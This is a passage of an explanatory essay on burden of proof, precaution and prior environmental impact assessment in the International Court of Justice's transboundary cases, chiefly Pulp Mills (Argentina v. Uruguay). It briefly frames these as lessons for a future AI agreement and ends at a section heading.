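# Precaution, burden of proof and prior risk assessment in the environmental cases of the International Court of Justice, and what an AI agreement could take from them

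## What do burden of proof, precaution and prior assessment mean in a dispute between states?

When one state accuses another of harming its environment, the burden of proof decides which of them loses if the judges cannot establish the facts. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a central ruling on this point, the International Court of Justice considered two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof, and that a state must assess the risk of significant harm to its neighbours before such a project goes ahead. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would also have to settle who must prove that an activity is dangerous and who must study the danger beforehand.

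### The Court and its two kinds of ruling

The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It has 15 judges, began work in 1946 and sits in The Hague. Only states can be parties to its lawsuits, which are called contentious cases. A company, a campaign group or a farmer whose field has been poisoned cannot sue there, although the farmer's state may take up the claim as its own.

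The International Court of Justice cannot open a case on its own initiative, and it hears disputes only between states that have consented. Its short public guide, *The Court at a glance*, lists three ways to consent. Two states may agree to submit a particular dispute. They may have joined a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. Or each may have declared in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made the same declaration. Argentina relied on a clause in a 1975 treaty about the River Uruguay, so the judges declined to hear its complaints about noise, bad odours and the look of the mill, which the treaty did not cover.

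A judgment in a contentious case binds the parties, and they cannot appeal. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a United Nations body, which usually decides for itself what to do with the answer. When the General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance, the International Court of Justice (1996) explained that the purpose of an advisory opinion is to give legal advice and not, at least directly, to settle disputes. The judges added that they would not necessarily have to evaluate complex and controversial scientific information in order to reply. The Court's advisory opinions, including the one on climate change of July 2025, are therefore good evidence of what the rules are but much weaker evidence of how the rules work when two sides' experts contradict each other and the Court has to decide between them.

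### Who loses when the evidence is balanced

Suppose a farmer's rice dies a few miles downstream from a factory across the border, and the farmer's state sues the factory's state. Experts for the farmer's state testify that the factory's effluent killed the crop. Equally qualified experts for the other side blame a fungus. After reading all the evidence, the judges still cannot tell what killed the rice.

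The judges must still decide, and the burden of proof determines which state loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The farmer's state claimed that the effluent killed the rice but has not proved it, so it loses. If the burden were reversed, the factory's state would have to prove the effluent harmless, and it would lose on the same evidence.

A claimant can fail to prove its case when experts disagree. In *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)*, an arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter, Warren, Greenshields and Hostie (1941) described New York's suit against New Jersey in the United States Supreme Court over the pollution of New York Bay. Some experts predicted foul smells and unsightly deposits. Others, whom the arbitrators described as equally reliable, were confident that the water would be clean enough. The Court denied New York an injunction for lack of proof.

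A state that asserts a fact must prove it, whichever side of the case it is on. *Evidence before international Tribunals* (Sandifer, 1975) quotes the jurist Witenberg, who says that a plaintiff carries the burden because it alleges facts, not because it is the plaintiff. The International Court of Justice applied the same principle to the factual claims of both applicant and respondent. So if the factory's state argues that its neighbour agreed to the discharge in a letter ten years ago, it must prove that the neighbour sent it. But the factory's state does not have to prove that a fungus killed the rice. It only has to make that explanation plausible enough to leave the judges unsure whether the effluent was responsible.

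The burden of production is the need to put forward some evidence on a point. It is lighter than the burden of proof and can shift between the parties. Suppose the farmer's state opens with laboratory tests showing the factory's solvent in the irrigation water. The factory's state could stay silent, but that would be unwise, so it produces its discharge records. The farmer's state now has to answer those records. The burden of proof stays with the farmer's state throughout, so that state still loses if the judges end up undecided.

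The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a court treats a fact as established. Judges seldom put a number on it, but suppose they think it 60 percent likely that the effluent killed the rice. If the standard is "more likely than not", the farmer's state wins. If it is "clear and convincing evidence", the phrase the Supreme Court used in New York's case, the farmer's state probably loses, even though its account is more likely than not to be true. The burden of proof decides more cases when the standard is higher, because the side that carries it loses the ties and also some cases in which it has the stronger evidence.

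States cannot easily predict which standard of proof an international tribunal will apply. In *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication*, Zavala Achurra and Salas Kantor call the application of the standard elusive and find that it often depends on whose evidence the tribunal considers more persuasive.

### Known risks and uncertain ones

The duty of prevention obliges a state to use the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to the environment of other states. As customary law, it binds states through their general practice, without a treaty. It fits risks that people already understand. For example, both states may accept that a factory's solvent kills rice, and argue about what the factory's state did to keep it out of the river.

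Precaution applies to risks that are scientifically uncertain. Suppose the solvent is new, and two small studies point to lasting damage to the soil while three others find none. The usual formula comes from the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a set of 27 principles adopted at a United Nations conference. The declaration is not itself a treaty. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent it.

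The principle applies only where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective, and states apply it according to their capabilities. It addresses when governments should act and contains no rule about who must prove what in court, so Argentina and Uruguay could argue over whether such a rule follows from it.

There is still no agreement on how much evidence of a risk should be enough to trigger precaution. Kanehara (2024), in *Applicability of the Precautionary Principle Reconsidered*, argues that precaution demands more of states than prevention does, so it should apply under stricter conditions. Otherwise, she argues, whoever raises a risk first would win. Her concern is fair, but stricter conditions would be hardest to meet for the party with the least access to the facts.

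Prior assessment is a way of learning whether there is a risk. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study, made before a project starts, of its likely effects on the environment. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration calls for an EIA, "as a national instrument", when a proposed activity is "likely to have a significant adverse impact" and a national authority has to decide on it. Someone must therefore judge the likely impact before knowing whether an EIA is due. A preliminary assessment, which is a shorter first check, settles that question. Principle 19 adds that states should notify neighbours whom an activity may seriously affect, and consult them early.

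Lawyers call the duties to assess, notify and consult procedural obligations, and the duty to prevent harm a substantive one. A state can breach its procedural obligations without breaching the substantive one, as the Court found Uruguay had done in *Pulp Mills*.

### A smelter, a minefield and nuclear weapons

The duty of prevention goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Sulphur dioxide from a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged land in the state of Washington. Canada agreed in a 1935 treaty to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments left the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to a summary by InforMEA, a portal on environmental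 law.

Their second decision, in 1941, dealt with the future. Warren, Greenshields and Hostie knew of no earlier international ruling on air or water pollution, so they drew on the US Supreme Court's cases between American states. They concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, "when the case is of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Canada had not questioned the general principle. The arbitrators remarked that the real difficulty was to determine what counts as an injurious act.

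Kanehara reads the two conditions as limits on the duty, which spare industry unnecessary burdens. In the New York case, however, the same words described what a complaining state had to show before a court would restrain its neighbour, which makes them a rule about proof. On either reading, a state with only suggestive evidence could not have relied on the award. Precaution later addressed that gap.

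The second source is a case about naval mines rather than pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Strait, with serious loss of life. The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). They did so because Albania had known about the minefield and warned nobody, according to the full text, the Court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949). They did not find that Albania had laid the mines, and they never learned who had. Their decision rested partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states.

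The word "knowingly" is awkward to apply in environmental law because a government that never studies a factory's effluent may truthfully say that it did not know of the harm. A duty to assess the risk beforehand makes that defence much weaker.

The International Court of Justice stated the duty in general terms in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, although neither that opinion nor the 1949 ruling was about the environment as such. It declared that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. This extended the duty beyond border disputes to places that belong to nobody, such as the high seas. In wartime, the court said, environmental treaties did not deprive a state of its right of self-defence, but the state still had to weigh the environment in judging what was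 necessary and proportionate. In *Pulp Mills*, the court derived the duty of prevention in its present form from the 1949 and 1996 rulings.

### A duty to take care

The duty of prevention requires due diligence, which is a standard of conduct. A state must take the care that the risk calls for, and harm alone does not put it in breach. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators cited a Swiss example. The canton of Soleure sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting. After Argovia drew up plans for safety improvements, the court allowed shooting to resume once the work was complete, although some risk would remain. The court thought Soleure's demand that all danger disappear went too far.

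In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that care requires appropriate rules, a certain level of vigilance in enforcing them, and administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring what they do. If the factory's state had licensed the factory, limited its discharge, inspected it regularly and fined it for an earlier leak, the state might still have met its duty even if solvent escaped and killed the rice. If it had passed a strict law but never sent an inspector, the law would not be enough to meet that duty. The state is responsible for its own lack of care, not for the company's conduct.

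In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) said that how much care a state must take depends on the obligation at stake, the state of scientific knowledge, the size of the risk, the urgency of the matter, and the state's development and national circumstances, among other factors. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", but on the duty to pursue domestic measures against emissions, it asked states for their best efforts, not a guarantee that they would reach their targets. Precaution is also part of this standard, and Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the Court as unequivocal that it applies where the science is uncertain.

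### Who holds the evidence

Due diligence makes the complaining state's task harder. The farmer's state has to prove both that the effluent killed the rice and that officials in the factory's state failed to take proper care. It has the dead crop and samples from its own stretch of river, but the factory's state has the permit file, the inspection reports and the discharge records, and can order the factory to hand over more.

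In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim state is "often unable to furnish direct proof" of what happened on territory another state controls, and allowed it to rely more freely on inferences. But the Court also held that control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court expected the respondent to co-operate by providing evidence in its possession, but did not shift the burden of proof.

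The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators could seek the missing evidence themselves, because their treaty gave them power to investigate. In 1938 they told the two governments that the data were inadequate for a permanent decision, and they got more than two extra years. They appointed technical consultants, who could require regular reports on the smelter's operations. The consultants also measured the gas with ground recorders, captive balloons and aeroplane flights. Canada had to cover the expenses of this trial period. Without such an arrangement, the complaining state usually has to prove its case even though the other state usually holds the information.

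## Why did the Court refuse to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills?

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove its mill harmless, or at least that both states should carry the burden of proof equally. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in three short paragraphs, finding nothing in the precautionary approach or the river treaty to displace the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. It then went through the evidence pollutant by pollutant, and Argentina failed to prove its case on any of them.

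### Two mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries signed a treaty on sharing it, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and set up a joint commission known by its Spanish acronym, CARU. Each country's delegation has one vote, so CARU can make a decision only if both agree. Its tasks include setting water-quality standards and monitoring the river.

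Under Articles 7 to 12 of the Statute, a country that plans works large enough to affect the river must first inform CARU. The commission has 30 days to make a preliminary decision on whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If the commission finds that it might, or its members cannot agree, the planning country must send its neighbour enough technical data to judge the probable impact. The neighbour has 180 days to object. After an objection, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate, and if they fail, either can go to the Court.

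Uruguay did not follow this sequence for either mill. The Spanish company ENCE presented the Uruguayan authorities with an EIA and plans for a mill near Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú, in July 2002. CARU asked Uruguay for the EIA in October 2002 and again in April 2003, and received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay gave the mill its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the EIA on 27 October.

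The Finnish company Botnia then proposed a second mill, Orion, a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay authorised it on 14 February 2005 without sending CARU any document about it, and Argentina received the file between August 2005 and January 2006. Uruguay pointed out that the companies themselves had told CARU about their plans. The Court answered that information from a company cannot replace the state's own duty to inform.

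Uruguay's foreign minister told the Senate in November 2003 that referring the ENCE project to CARU would mean accepting that the project might affect the river, and in his view it would not. Vinuesa (2010) quoted the speech in *Pulp Mills (Diss. Op. Vinuesa)* as evidence that Uruguay had deliberately avoided the procedure. Argentina had chosen Vinuesa as a judge ad hoc because no judge on the bench had its nationality, and Uruguay had also chosen a judge ad hoc.

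A joint technical group met 12 times to negotiate, while Uruguay kept approving construction work. The talks collapsed early in 2006. Argentina sued that May and asked the Court to halt construction until it ruled. In July the Court declined, but warned that Uruguay was building at its own risk. ENCE gave up its site in September. Botnia finished the Orion mill, which started operating on 9 November 2007, almost two years before the hearings.

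The delay changed what the two sides could prove. Keith (2010) points out in *Separate opinion of Judge Keith* that Argentina filed its second round of written argument less than three months after the mill opened, when it could do little more than suggest possible effects. By the time of the hearings, both countries had many months of measurements from the river. Precaution matters most before a plant is built, when nobody can measure its effects, but the judges ruled on it after these measurements had been taken.

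The Court found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and by 11 votes to 3 that it had not breached its substantive ones. The burden of proof hardly mattered to the procedural finding, because the record contained the dates of the authorisations and of the letters to Argentina, but it mattered a great deal to the finding on pollution.

### What the two sides argued

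Argentina argued that the 1975 Statute takes a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove that the Orion mill would not cause significant damage. It also made a more modest argument, that the Statute places an equal burden on both countries, so Uruguay would have to persuade the judges that the mill was harmless and Argentina that it was harmful.

The milder argument does not settle who loses when neither side persuades the judges, because both sides carry the burden of proof equally and both have failed to meet it. The argument makes better sense as a claim about the burden of production, meaning that Uruguay could not just wait for Argentina to produce all the evidence.

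Uruguay replied that Argentina, as the applicant, bore the burden of proof. It argued that precaution could not reverse this burden without an explicit treaty provision, and the Statute contained none. It added that even if the burden did shift, the result would be the same, because Argentina's case was manifestly weak and the judges had extensive independent evidence before them.

### Three paragraphs on the burden of proof

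The Court began with the ordinary rule, *onus probandi incumbit actori*. The cases it cited concerned maritime boundaries, sovereignty over islands, military intervention and genocide, not pollution, so the Court was treating an environmental dispute like any other. Uruguay's version of the rule was slightly wrong, because Argentina carried the burden as the party alleging pollution, not as the applicant.

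In the next paragraph of the judgment, the Court said that the applicant should submit the relevant evidence "in the first instance", but that the respondent should still co-operate by providing any evidence it has that could help the Court. The Court attached no penalty to a failure to co-operate. In particular, it did not mention an adverse inference, which is a conclusion of fact drawn against a party because it fails to produce evidence it has or should have.

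Vinuesa thought this far too mild. He argued that Uruguay had broken a binding duty to supply information to CARU and Argentina, and that the Court had turned that duty into "a mere goodwill gesture". He accepted the ordinary rule on the burden of proof and agreed that a procedural breach does not necessarily reverse it, but he would have required Uruguay to provide the evidence that was missing because of its breach.

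The International Court of Justice dealt with precaution in a single sentence, holding that a precautionary approach "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the Statute, but that this does not mean it reverses the burden of proof. In the next sentence, the Court rejected the milder argument that the Statute places the burden equally on both parties, because nothing in the Statute indicates that it does. Vinuesa disagreed, citing Article 12, which he read as obliging both countries to bring an unresolved disagreement to the Court, while the majority read it as allowing them to do so.

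The Court did not explain why a reversal "does not follow" from precaution, but a reason is easy to supply. Precaution concerns when a government must act, not who must prove what in court. Even if a government had to act on suggestive evidence, its neighbour could still have to prove that the government had such evidence and ignored it.

Argentina's argument also has some force, because if the complaining state must prove actual harm, the same scientific uncertainty that is supposed to trigger precaution will defeat its claim. Which argument is stronger depends on what the complaining state has to prove. When the science is unsettled, it can feasibly show that a neighbour disregarded a plausible risk, but it often cannot show that a particular factory caused a particular injury.

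In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2010), the judge complained that the majority had mentioned legal principles, including precaution, only in passing. Both countries had invoked such principles, and he could not understand why his colleagues preferred not to discuss them. He still voted with the majority because he thought its findings were what a strict valuation of the evidence allowed.

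The ruling is narrow, because the Court accepted that precaution can influence what a treaty obligation means. Precaution could, for instance, affect how serious a warning must be before due diligence requires a government to respond. But the judges gave no example of their own and did not return to precaution when they assessed the pollutants.

The Court also left room for a treaty to allocate the burden differently. It checked whether the Statute placed the burden on both parties, which would have been pointless if states could not agree on such a rule. It also did not adopt Uruguay's position that the provision must be explicit. Even so, drafters who want to shift the burden would be wise to say so explicitly, since a general commitment to protect a river was not enough.

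### Who could measure what

Argentina complained that Uruguay had much greater, if not exclusive, access to the facts about the mill's discharges. The Court disagreed because Argentina had generated a great deal of data itself, and Uruguay's material was either public or had been available to Argentina during the proceedings.

The parties had plenty of data. Keith counted 30 monitoring sites, from more than 30 kilometres upstream of the mill to 20 kilometres downstream. Argentina ran 10 of them, Uruguay's environment agency DINAMA ran 16 and Botnia ran 4. Argentina's main scientific report, by teams from two universities, was over 400 pages long. The two sides argued about how to interpret the measurements, but neither challenged the details of the other's.

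Vinuesa objected that Argentina could sample only from its own side of the river, not from Uruguay's side, where the mill discharges its effluent, or at the mill itself. He and Keith are describing different places. The two countries were on a fairly equal footing out in the river, but the monitoring station at the discharge pipe belonged to Botnia, which reported to DINAMA.

EcoMetrix, a consultancy, reviewed the mill's performance for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, which had helped finance the project. It relied on data from Botnia, DINAMA, Uruguay's state water company and some independent laboratories. Although the analysis was independent of Uruguay, much of the sampling behind it was not.

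To decide whether a discharge counted as harmful, the judges compared the measurements with CARU's standards, with national regulations and with the conditions in the mill's permit.

### Oxygen, phosphorus and a bloom of algae

Fish and other river life need dissolved oxygen, and CARU requires at least 5.6 milligrams per litre. Argentina alleged for the first time at the hearings that the average had fallen to 3.8 after the mill opened, which would have been a clear violation. It took the figure from a report by Uruguay's water company. Uruguay answered that Argentina had misread the Spanish, and that the figure was for *oxidabilidad* (demand for oxygen), for which a low value is good, rather than *oxígeno disuelto* (dissolved oxygen).

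The judges agreed with Uruguay. A 2009 DINAMA report gave an average oxygen level of 9.4 milligrams per litre, and EcoMetrix's samples from February to October 2008 were all above the minimum. Argentina's own scientific report described the river's oxygen pattern as normal. The evidence on this point was so one-sided that Argentina would have lost wherever the burden lay.

Phosphorus, which feeds algae, was more difficult because everyone agreed that the river contained too much of it. Neither CARU nor Argentina had set a limit for it, so the judges used Uruguay's limits. The mill's effluent averaged 0.59 milligrams per litre in 2008, below the effluent limit of 5. But the river exceeded the limit of 0.025 milligrams per litre for water used for purposes such as drinking and bathing.

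According to figures that Argentina did not dispute, about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus entered the river each year, and the mill contributed some 15 tonnes in 2008, less than 0.1 percent of the total. The Court called the mill's share insignificant and found no breach, taking into account the river's condition before the mill opened and Uruguay's measures to compensate for the discharge.

This finding can be criticised on a ground that has little to do with the burden of proof. DINAMA itself had warned in 2005 that the mill's nitrogen and phosphorus would be roughly equivalent to the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. It considered it inappropriate to authorise any discharge that worsened a critical value, "even in cases in which the increase is considered insignificant by the company", and accepted the project only on condition that reductions elsewhere made up for the increase.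 Botnia and the state water company agreed in April 2008 to treat Fray Bentos's sewage for this purpose. By then the mill had been running for five months, and Vinuesa noted that the agreement was still at the project stage. One can argue that Uruguay should have secured these reductions first without proving any further fact about the river.

On 4 February 2009 a bloom of blue-green algae appeared on the river. Argentina blamed nutrients from the mill, citing satellite images and effluent products found in the bloom. Uruguay suggested that the algae came from far upstream, or that carnival crowds in Gualeguaychú had produced extra sewage. Both countries agreed that such blooms depend on warmth, slow or reversed flow and plenty of nutrients, all of which could occur in the river without the mill. Argentina did not establish to the judges' satisfaction that the mill had caused the bloom. The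 judges did not find that carnival visitors had caused it, and Uruguay did not have to prove that.

### Chlorine compounds, dioxins and detergents

Pulp mills are also tested for AOX, a combined measure of chlorine and similar elements bound in organic compounds, some of which persist in the environment. The Orion mill's limit was 6 milligrams per litre, but its effluent reached 13 on 9 January 2008. The permit allowed the operator to average its results over a year, and the judges said they could not find a breach without convincing evidence of a lasting problem.

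Vinuesa objected that the Court had cited no figure to show that the yearly average was within the limit. This is a good objection, because Argentina had no access to the discharge pipe and could not have measured the average itself. But the reports in the record showed the AOX limit exceeded on only one day, which suggests an isolated episode.

Argentina's case on dioxins was weak. Argentina accepted that concentrations in the sediment were generally very low and did not allege that they exceeded any standard. It relied on a rising trend and on one fish, a sábalo, with elevated levels. Uruguay replied that the sábalo migrates over long distances, that many other industries operate along the river, and that dioxin levels in the mill's effluent were not measurably higher than those already in the river. The Court found no clear evidence linking the dioxins to the mill.

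The claim about nonylphenols, which can come from industrial detergents, was stronger. Argentina had made 46 measurements in the water and reported the highest concentrations opposite and just downstream of the mill and in the algal bloom, with lower ones further away in both directions. It also reported that concentrations rose rapidly in the sediment near the mill, although that comparison began in September 2006, more than a year before the mill opened.

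Uruguay had little data of its own to set against this because, as Keith records, nonylphenols were the one disputed substance that DINAMA's monitoring programme did not cover. Uruguay relied instead on sworn statements from Botnia officials that the mill had never used the chemicals. The Court noted the denial and found that Argentina had not produced clear evidence linking the chemicals to the mill.

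Taking all the pollutants together, the judges found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence or that the discharges had caused harm. They concluded that Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution.

### How convincing did the evidence have to be?

The Court did not name a standard of proof. It asked for "clear" evidence in some places and "convincing" or "sufficient" evidence in others, and it used the word "conclusive" in its conclusion, although these words set different requirements.

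In *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*, Greenwood tried to fill the gap by proposing a standard of proof. In 2007, the Court had required "proof at a high level of certainty" in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia because the charge was so grave. Greenwood inferred that less serious charges need less proof. Breaching a treaty about a shared river is serious, he wrote, but not comparable to genocide. He added that a high standard would make it all but impossible for a state to prove its case in an environmental dispute. He concluded that Argentina had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

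Greenwood's standard would help complaining states considerably without moving the burden of proof. But he wrote only for himself, and he agreed with the majority that Argentina had not met even this lower standard. His opinion makes it harder to argue that Argentina lost merely because the judges demanded too much proof, although he did not go through the pollutants one by one to show how he reached his conclusion.

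### Experts whom nobody could question

Both countries put some of their scientists on their legal teams, where they addressed the judges as counsel. Unlike expert witnesses, counsel do not make a formal declaration to the Court or answer questions from the other side and the judges. Sands (2010), who was one of Argentina's lawyers, explains in *Water and international law* that this practice saves the time that questioning would take but leaves the evidence untested. In an earlier case about dams on the Danube, the parties had filed more than 10,000 pages, over three quarters of them scientific, and the judges heard only about 13 hours of argument a week for three weeks.

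Both parties had experts address the Court as counsel. The Court said it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses, and Judge Greenwood called the practice unhelpful to the judges and unfair to the other party. The two countries also disagreed about whose reports deserved trust. Uruguay wanted the Court to give "special weight" to the International Finance Corporation's experts, while Argentina wanted it to consider each author's independence and the quality of each report. The Court declined to rank the reports in general. It said that it was responsible for deciding which facts were relevant and what the evidence was worth, and that it would mainly weigh the data rather than the experts' conflicting interpretations.

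Two of the three judges who voted against the finding on pollution considered this method unsound. In the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, they argued that judges cannot assess such material without expert help. Their examples included the choice between two- and three-dimensional models of the river's flow, how phosphorus binds to sediment, and the chain of causes behind an algal bloom. They wrote that the majority, by applying the usual burden of proof, had required Argentina to prove claims that the Court itself could not fully understand.

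In their joint dissent, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma wanted the Court to investigate the facts further before relying on the burden of proof, but not to reverse it. Under its Rules, the Court could have told the parties to produce more evidence and bring experts for questioning. Under Article 50 of its Statute, it could have appointed independent experts and let both sides comment on their report. The Court had done this in *Corfu Channel*, where three naval experts examined whether Albania could have seen the minelaying from its coast. World Trade Organization panels usually appoint three to six experts in scientific disputes, and the parties discuss the experts' answers with them at a joint meeting.

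Al-Khasawneh and Simma also warned against "experts fantômes" (phantom experts), whom the Court consults without telling the parties. Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, had written that it fairly often employed mapmakers, geographers and other specialists in this way. The two judges thought this might be tolerable on a marginal point, but that in a case that depends on science, the parties must be able to see the advice and respond to it.

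Keith defended the majority. He noted that neither party had asked for independent experts and that an enquiry could hardly have added to the many thousands of measurements already in the record. An expert opinion would have covered the same questions the parties' own experts were already disputing. He considered that some of the hardest questions, such as how best to measure the river's flow, did not need an answer, and he found the rest relatively straightforward.

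His defence is persuasive for oxygen, where reading the right column of the table resolved the dispute. It is less persuasive for the algal bloom and the nonylphenols, where the parties disagreed about causes, because measured concentrations do not show where a chemical came from. An independent chemist could have examined what the mill used for cleaning and looked for other sources along the river. The findings might well have favoured Uruguay, but the judges would not have had to choose between Argentina's measurements and the sworn statements of the mill's own officials.

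The dissent also distinguishes an unproven claim from a disproven one. Argentina's failure to prove pollution was a good reason to reject its claim, but it did not prove that the mill was clean. Yet the majority, finding no conclusive evidence of pollution, formally held that Uruguay "has not breached" its obligations. Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the evidence, as the Court had handled it, could support neither that finding nor the opposite one, so they voted against it without concluding that Uruguay was in breach.

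### Would a different burden have changed the result?

As a fallback, Uruguay argued that it would have won even if it had carried the burden of proof. This is convincing for much of the case. Uruguay had good figures on oxygen, and Argentina did not contest the figures on phosphorus. Argentina also claimed that the mill had pushed phenolic substances above CARU's limit, but Uruguay's records showed that the river had exceeded the limit long before the mill opened, with the highest values on the Argentine side.

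Uruguay would have had more trouble with the nonylphenols, because sworn denials from a company with an interest in the outcome are weak evidence for a party that has to prove a negative. The outcome on the algal bloom could have depended on the standard of proof. If Uruguay had only needed to show that the mill was probably not the cause, the mill's tiny share of the river's phosphorus might have been enough. If it had needed to rule out the mill with clear and convincing evidence, it would probably have failed, since nobody knew what had caused the bloom. A reversed burden is therefore much harsher when the standard of proof is high.

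Even then, Argentina would not automatically have won. The duty to prevent pollution required only due diligence, and Uruguay could point to a permit with limits, continuous monitoring, and bleaching technology that met the European industry standard of the time. After an operating error at the mill in January 2009, DINAMA inspected the plant the next day and later ordered extra monitoring. The result could have changed only if the reversal had covered diligence as well as harm, or if the Court had accepted Argentina's separate argument that the Statute guaranteed there would be no pollution, which it also rejected.

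The strength of Uruguay's evidence therefore explains most of the outcome, and the burden of proof explains the rest. But Uruguay had that evidence largely because the mill had been running for nearly two years. Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that Article 12 of the river treaty gave the Court a different task, which was to step in and assess a project's risks before it went ahead. If the judges had done that in 2006, they would have had forecasts instead of measurements of the mill's effluent and a 400-page report on its effects, and the burden of proof would have mattered far more.

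Argentina's scientists described their main finding as changes that could serve as an "early warning" of major and less reversible damage. Keith counted this partly against Argentina, since warning of future damage comes close to admitting that serious damage has not yet happened. Under a precautionary approach, the same warning would be a reason to act. Keith connected the warning with Uruguay's obligation to monitor the mill and order remedies where necessary for as long as the mill operates.

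## When must a state assess transboundary risk before it acts?

Before a state starts an activity that could harm its neighbours' environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA), and if the EIA confirms the risk, it may have to notify and consult its neighbours. The Court developed this duty in *Pulp Mills* and in the joined Costa Rica–Nicaragua cases of 2015, and extended it to climate harm in 2025. It has largely let the state planning the activity decide what the EIA contains.

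### How EIAs became compulsory

Article 41 of the 1975 river treaty requires Argentina and Uruguay to protect the river and prevent its pollution, but does not mention environmental impact assessments (EIAs). Uruguay nevertheless accepted that the Orion mill needed one, so the two countries disagreed only about what it had to contain. Uruguay argued that international law requires only that an EIA cover a project's potential harm to people, property and the environment in other states, but not remote or purely speculative risks.

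The International Court of Justice did more than record that agreement. States sometimes choose treaty terms whose meaning can develop along with the law, and the Court read the duty to protect the river in this way. It found that so many states had accepted the practice of carrying out EIAs that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. The Court also found that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river without carrying out an EIA of their potential effects.

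The appeal to general international law matters most to states that have no river treaty with their neighbour, because it gives them the same right to expect an EIA. The Court did not list the state practice it relied on, but much of it consists of national laws. The United States was the first to make EIAs a legal duty, in the 1970s. Canada and Europe followed, and by the mid-1990s about 70 developing countries had some kind of EIA legislation. One can object that a domestic law shows only that a government finds EIAs useful, not that it believes it owes them to its neighbours, but neither Argentina nor Uruguay had reason to raise this objection.

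The Court then declined to say what an EIA must contain. Argentina had relied on the Espoo Convention of 1991, a detailed treaty on cross-border EIAs, but neither country had joined it. Argentina had also cited non-binding principles that the United Nations Environment Programme adopted in 1987, but under these an EIA need only be as detailed as the likely environmental significance of the effects warrants. The Court therefore left each state to determine the content in its own legislation or when it authorises the project. The state must consider the nature and size of the project, its likely adverse impact, and the need to exercise due diligence in conducting the assessment.

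The Court was firmer about timing, holding that a state must complete the EIA before it implements the project. Once operations begin, the state must monitor the effects, if necessary for as long as the project lasts. The river treaty set an earlier deadline for the EIA, requiring Uruguay to send it to Argentina before deciding whether the mill was environmentally viable. The earlier deadline matters because a government that has already issued a permit has less reason to take an unwelcome finding seriously.

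### Argentina's criticisms of the mill's EIA

Argentina complained that the EIA did not compare alternative sites. It considered Fray Bentos a bad choice because the river there is prone to excess nutrients and sometimes flows backwards, and because the largest settlement on the river is nearby. Uruguay answered that the large volume of water there would dilute the effluent, and that the site's suitability had been comprehensively studied.

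The Court noted that Botnia had evaluated four sites in 2003. The company rejected La Paloma because it had little fresh water and was an important bird habitat, Paso de los Toros because the river ran too low in the dry season, and Nueva Palmira because it was too close to homes, recreation areas and places of cultural importance. The Court took these details from a study for the International Finance Corporation dated September 2006, some 19 months after Uruguay had authorised the mill. It cited no other comparison of sites, only Uruguay's own assurances. When it ruled on the duty to inform CARU, however, the Court had not let the company act in the state's place.

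Argentina also argued that the site was unsuitable in itself. Its scientists had used sonar for about a year to measure the river's speed and direction at ten depths, and had fed the results into a three-dimensional model, while Botnia's EIA used a two-dimensional one. The judges saw no need to examine which model was better. They reasoned that CARU must have considered the river's capacity to absorb effluent when it set its water-quality standards, so they could not find a breach without proof that the mill's discharges had exceeded those standards.

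This reasoning uses later events to judge the EIA. But an EIA is a forecast, and whether its makers took proper care depends on what they knew and could have found out at the time, not on whether the forecast turned out to be right.

Both countries agreed that an EIA should include consulting the people whom the project was likely to affect. The Court found that none of the instruments Argentina cited created a legal obligation to do so, but that Uruguay had consulted them anyway. Argentine campaign groups took part in meetings in December 2003 and May 2004, and people from both countries submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns at a public hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004. The Court also counted as consultation more than 80 interviews that a mediation organisation, the Consensus Building Institute, held on both sides of the river between June and November 2005. Uruguay had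 already authorised the mill by then, so these interviews could not have influenced that decision.

### The three steps

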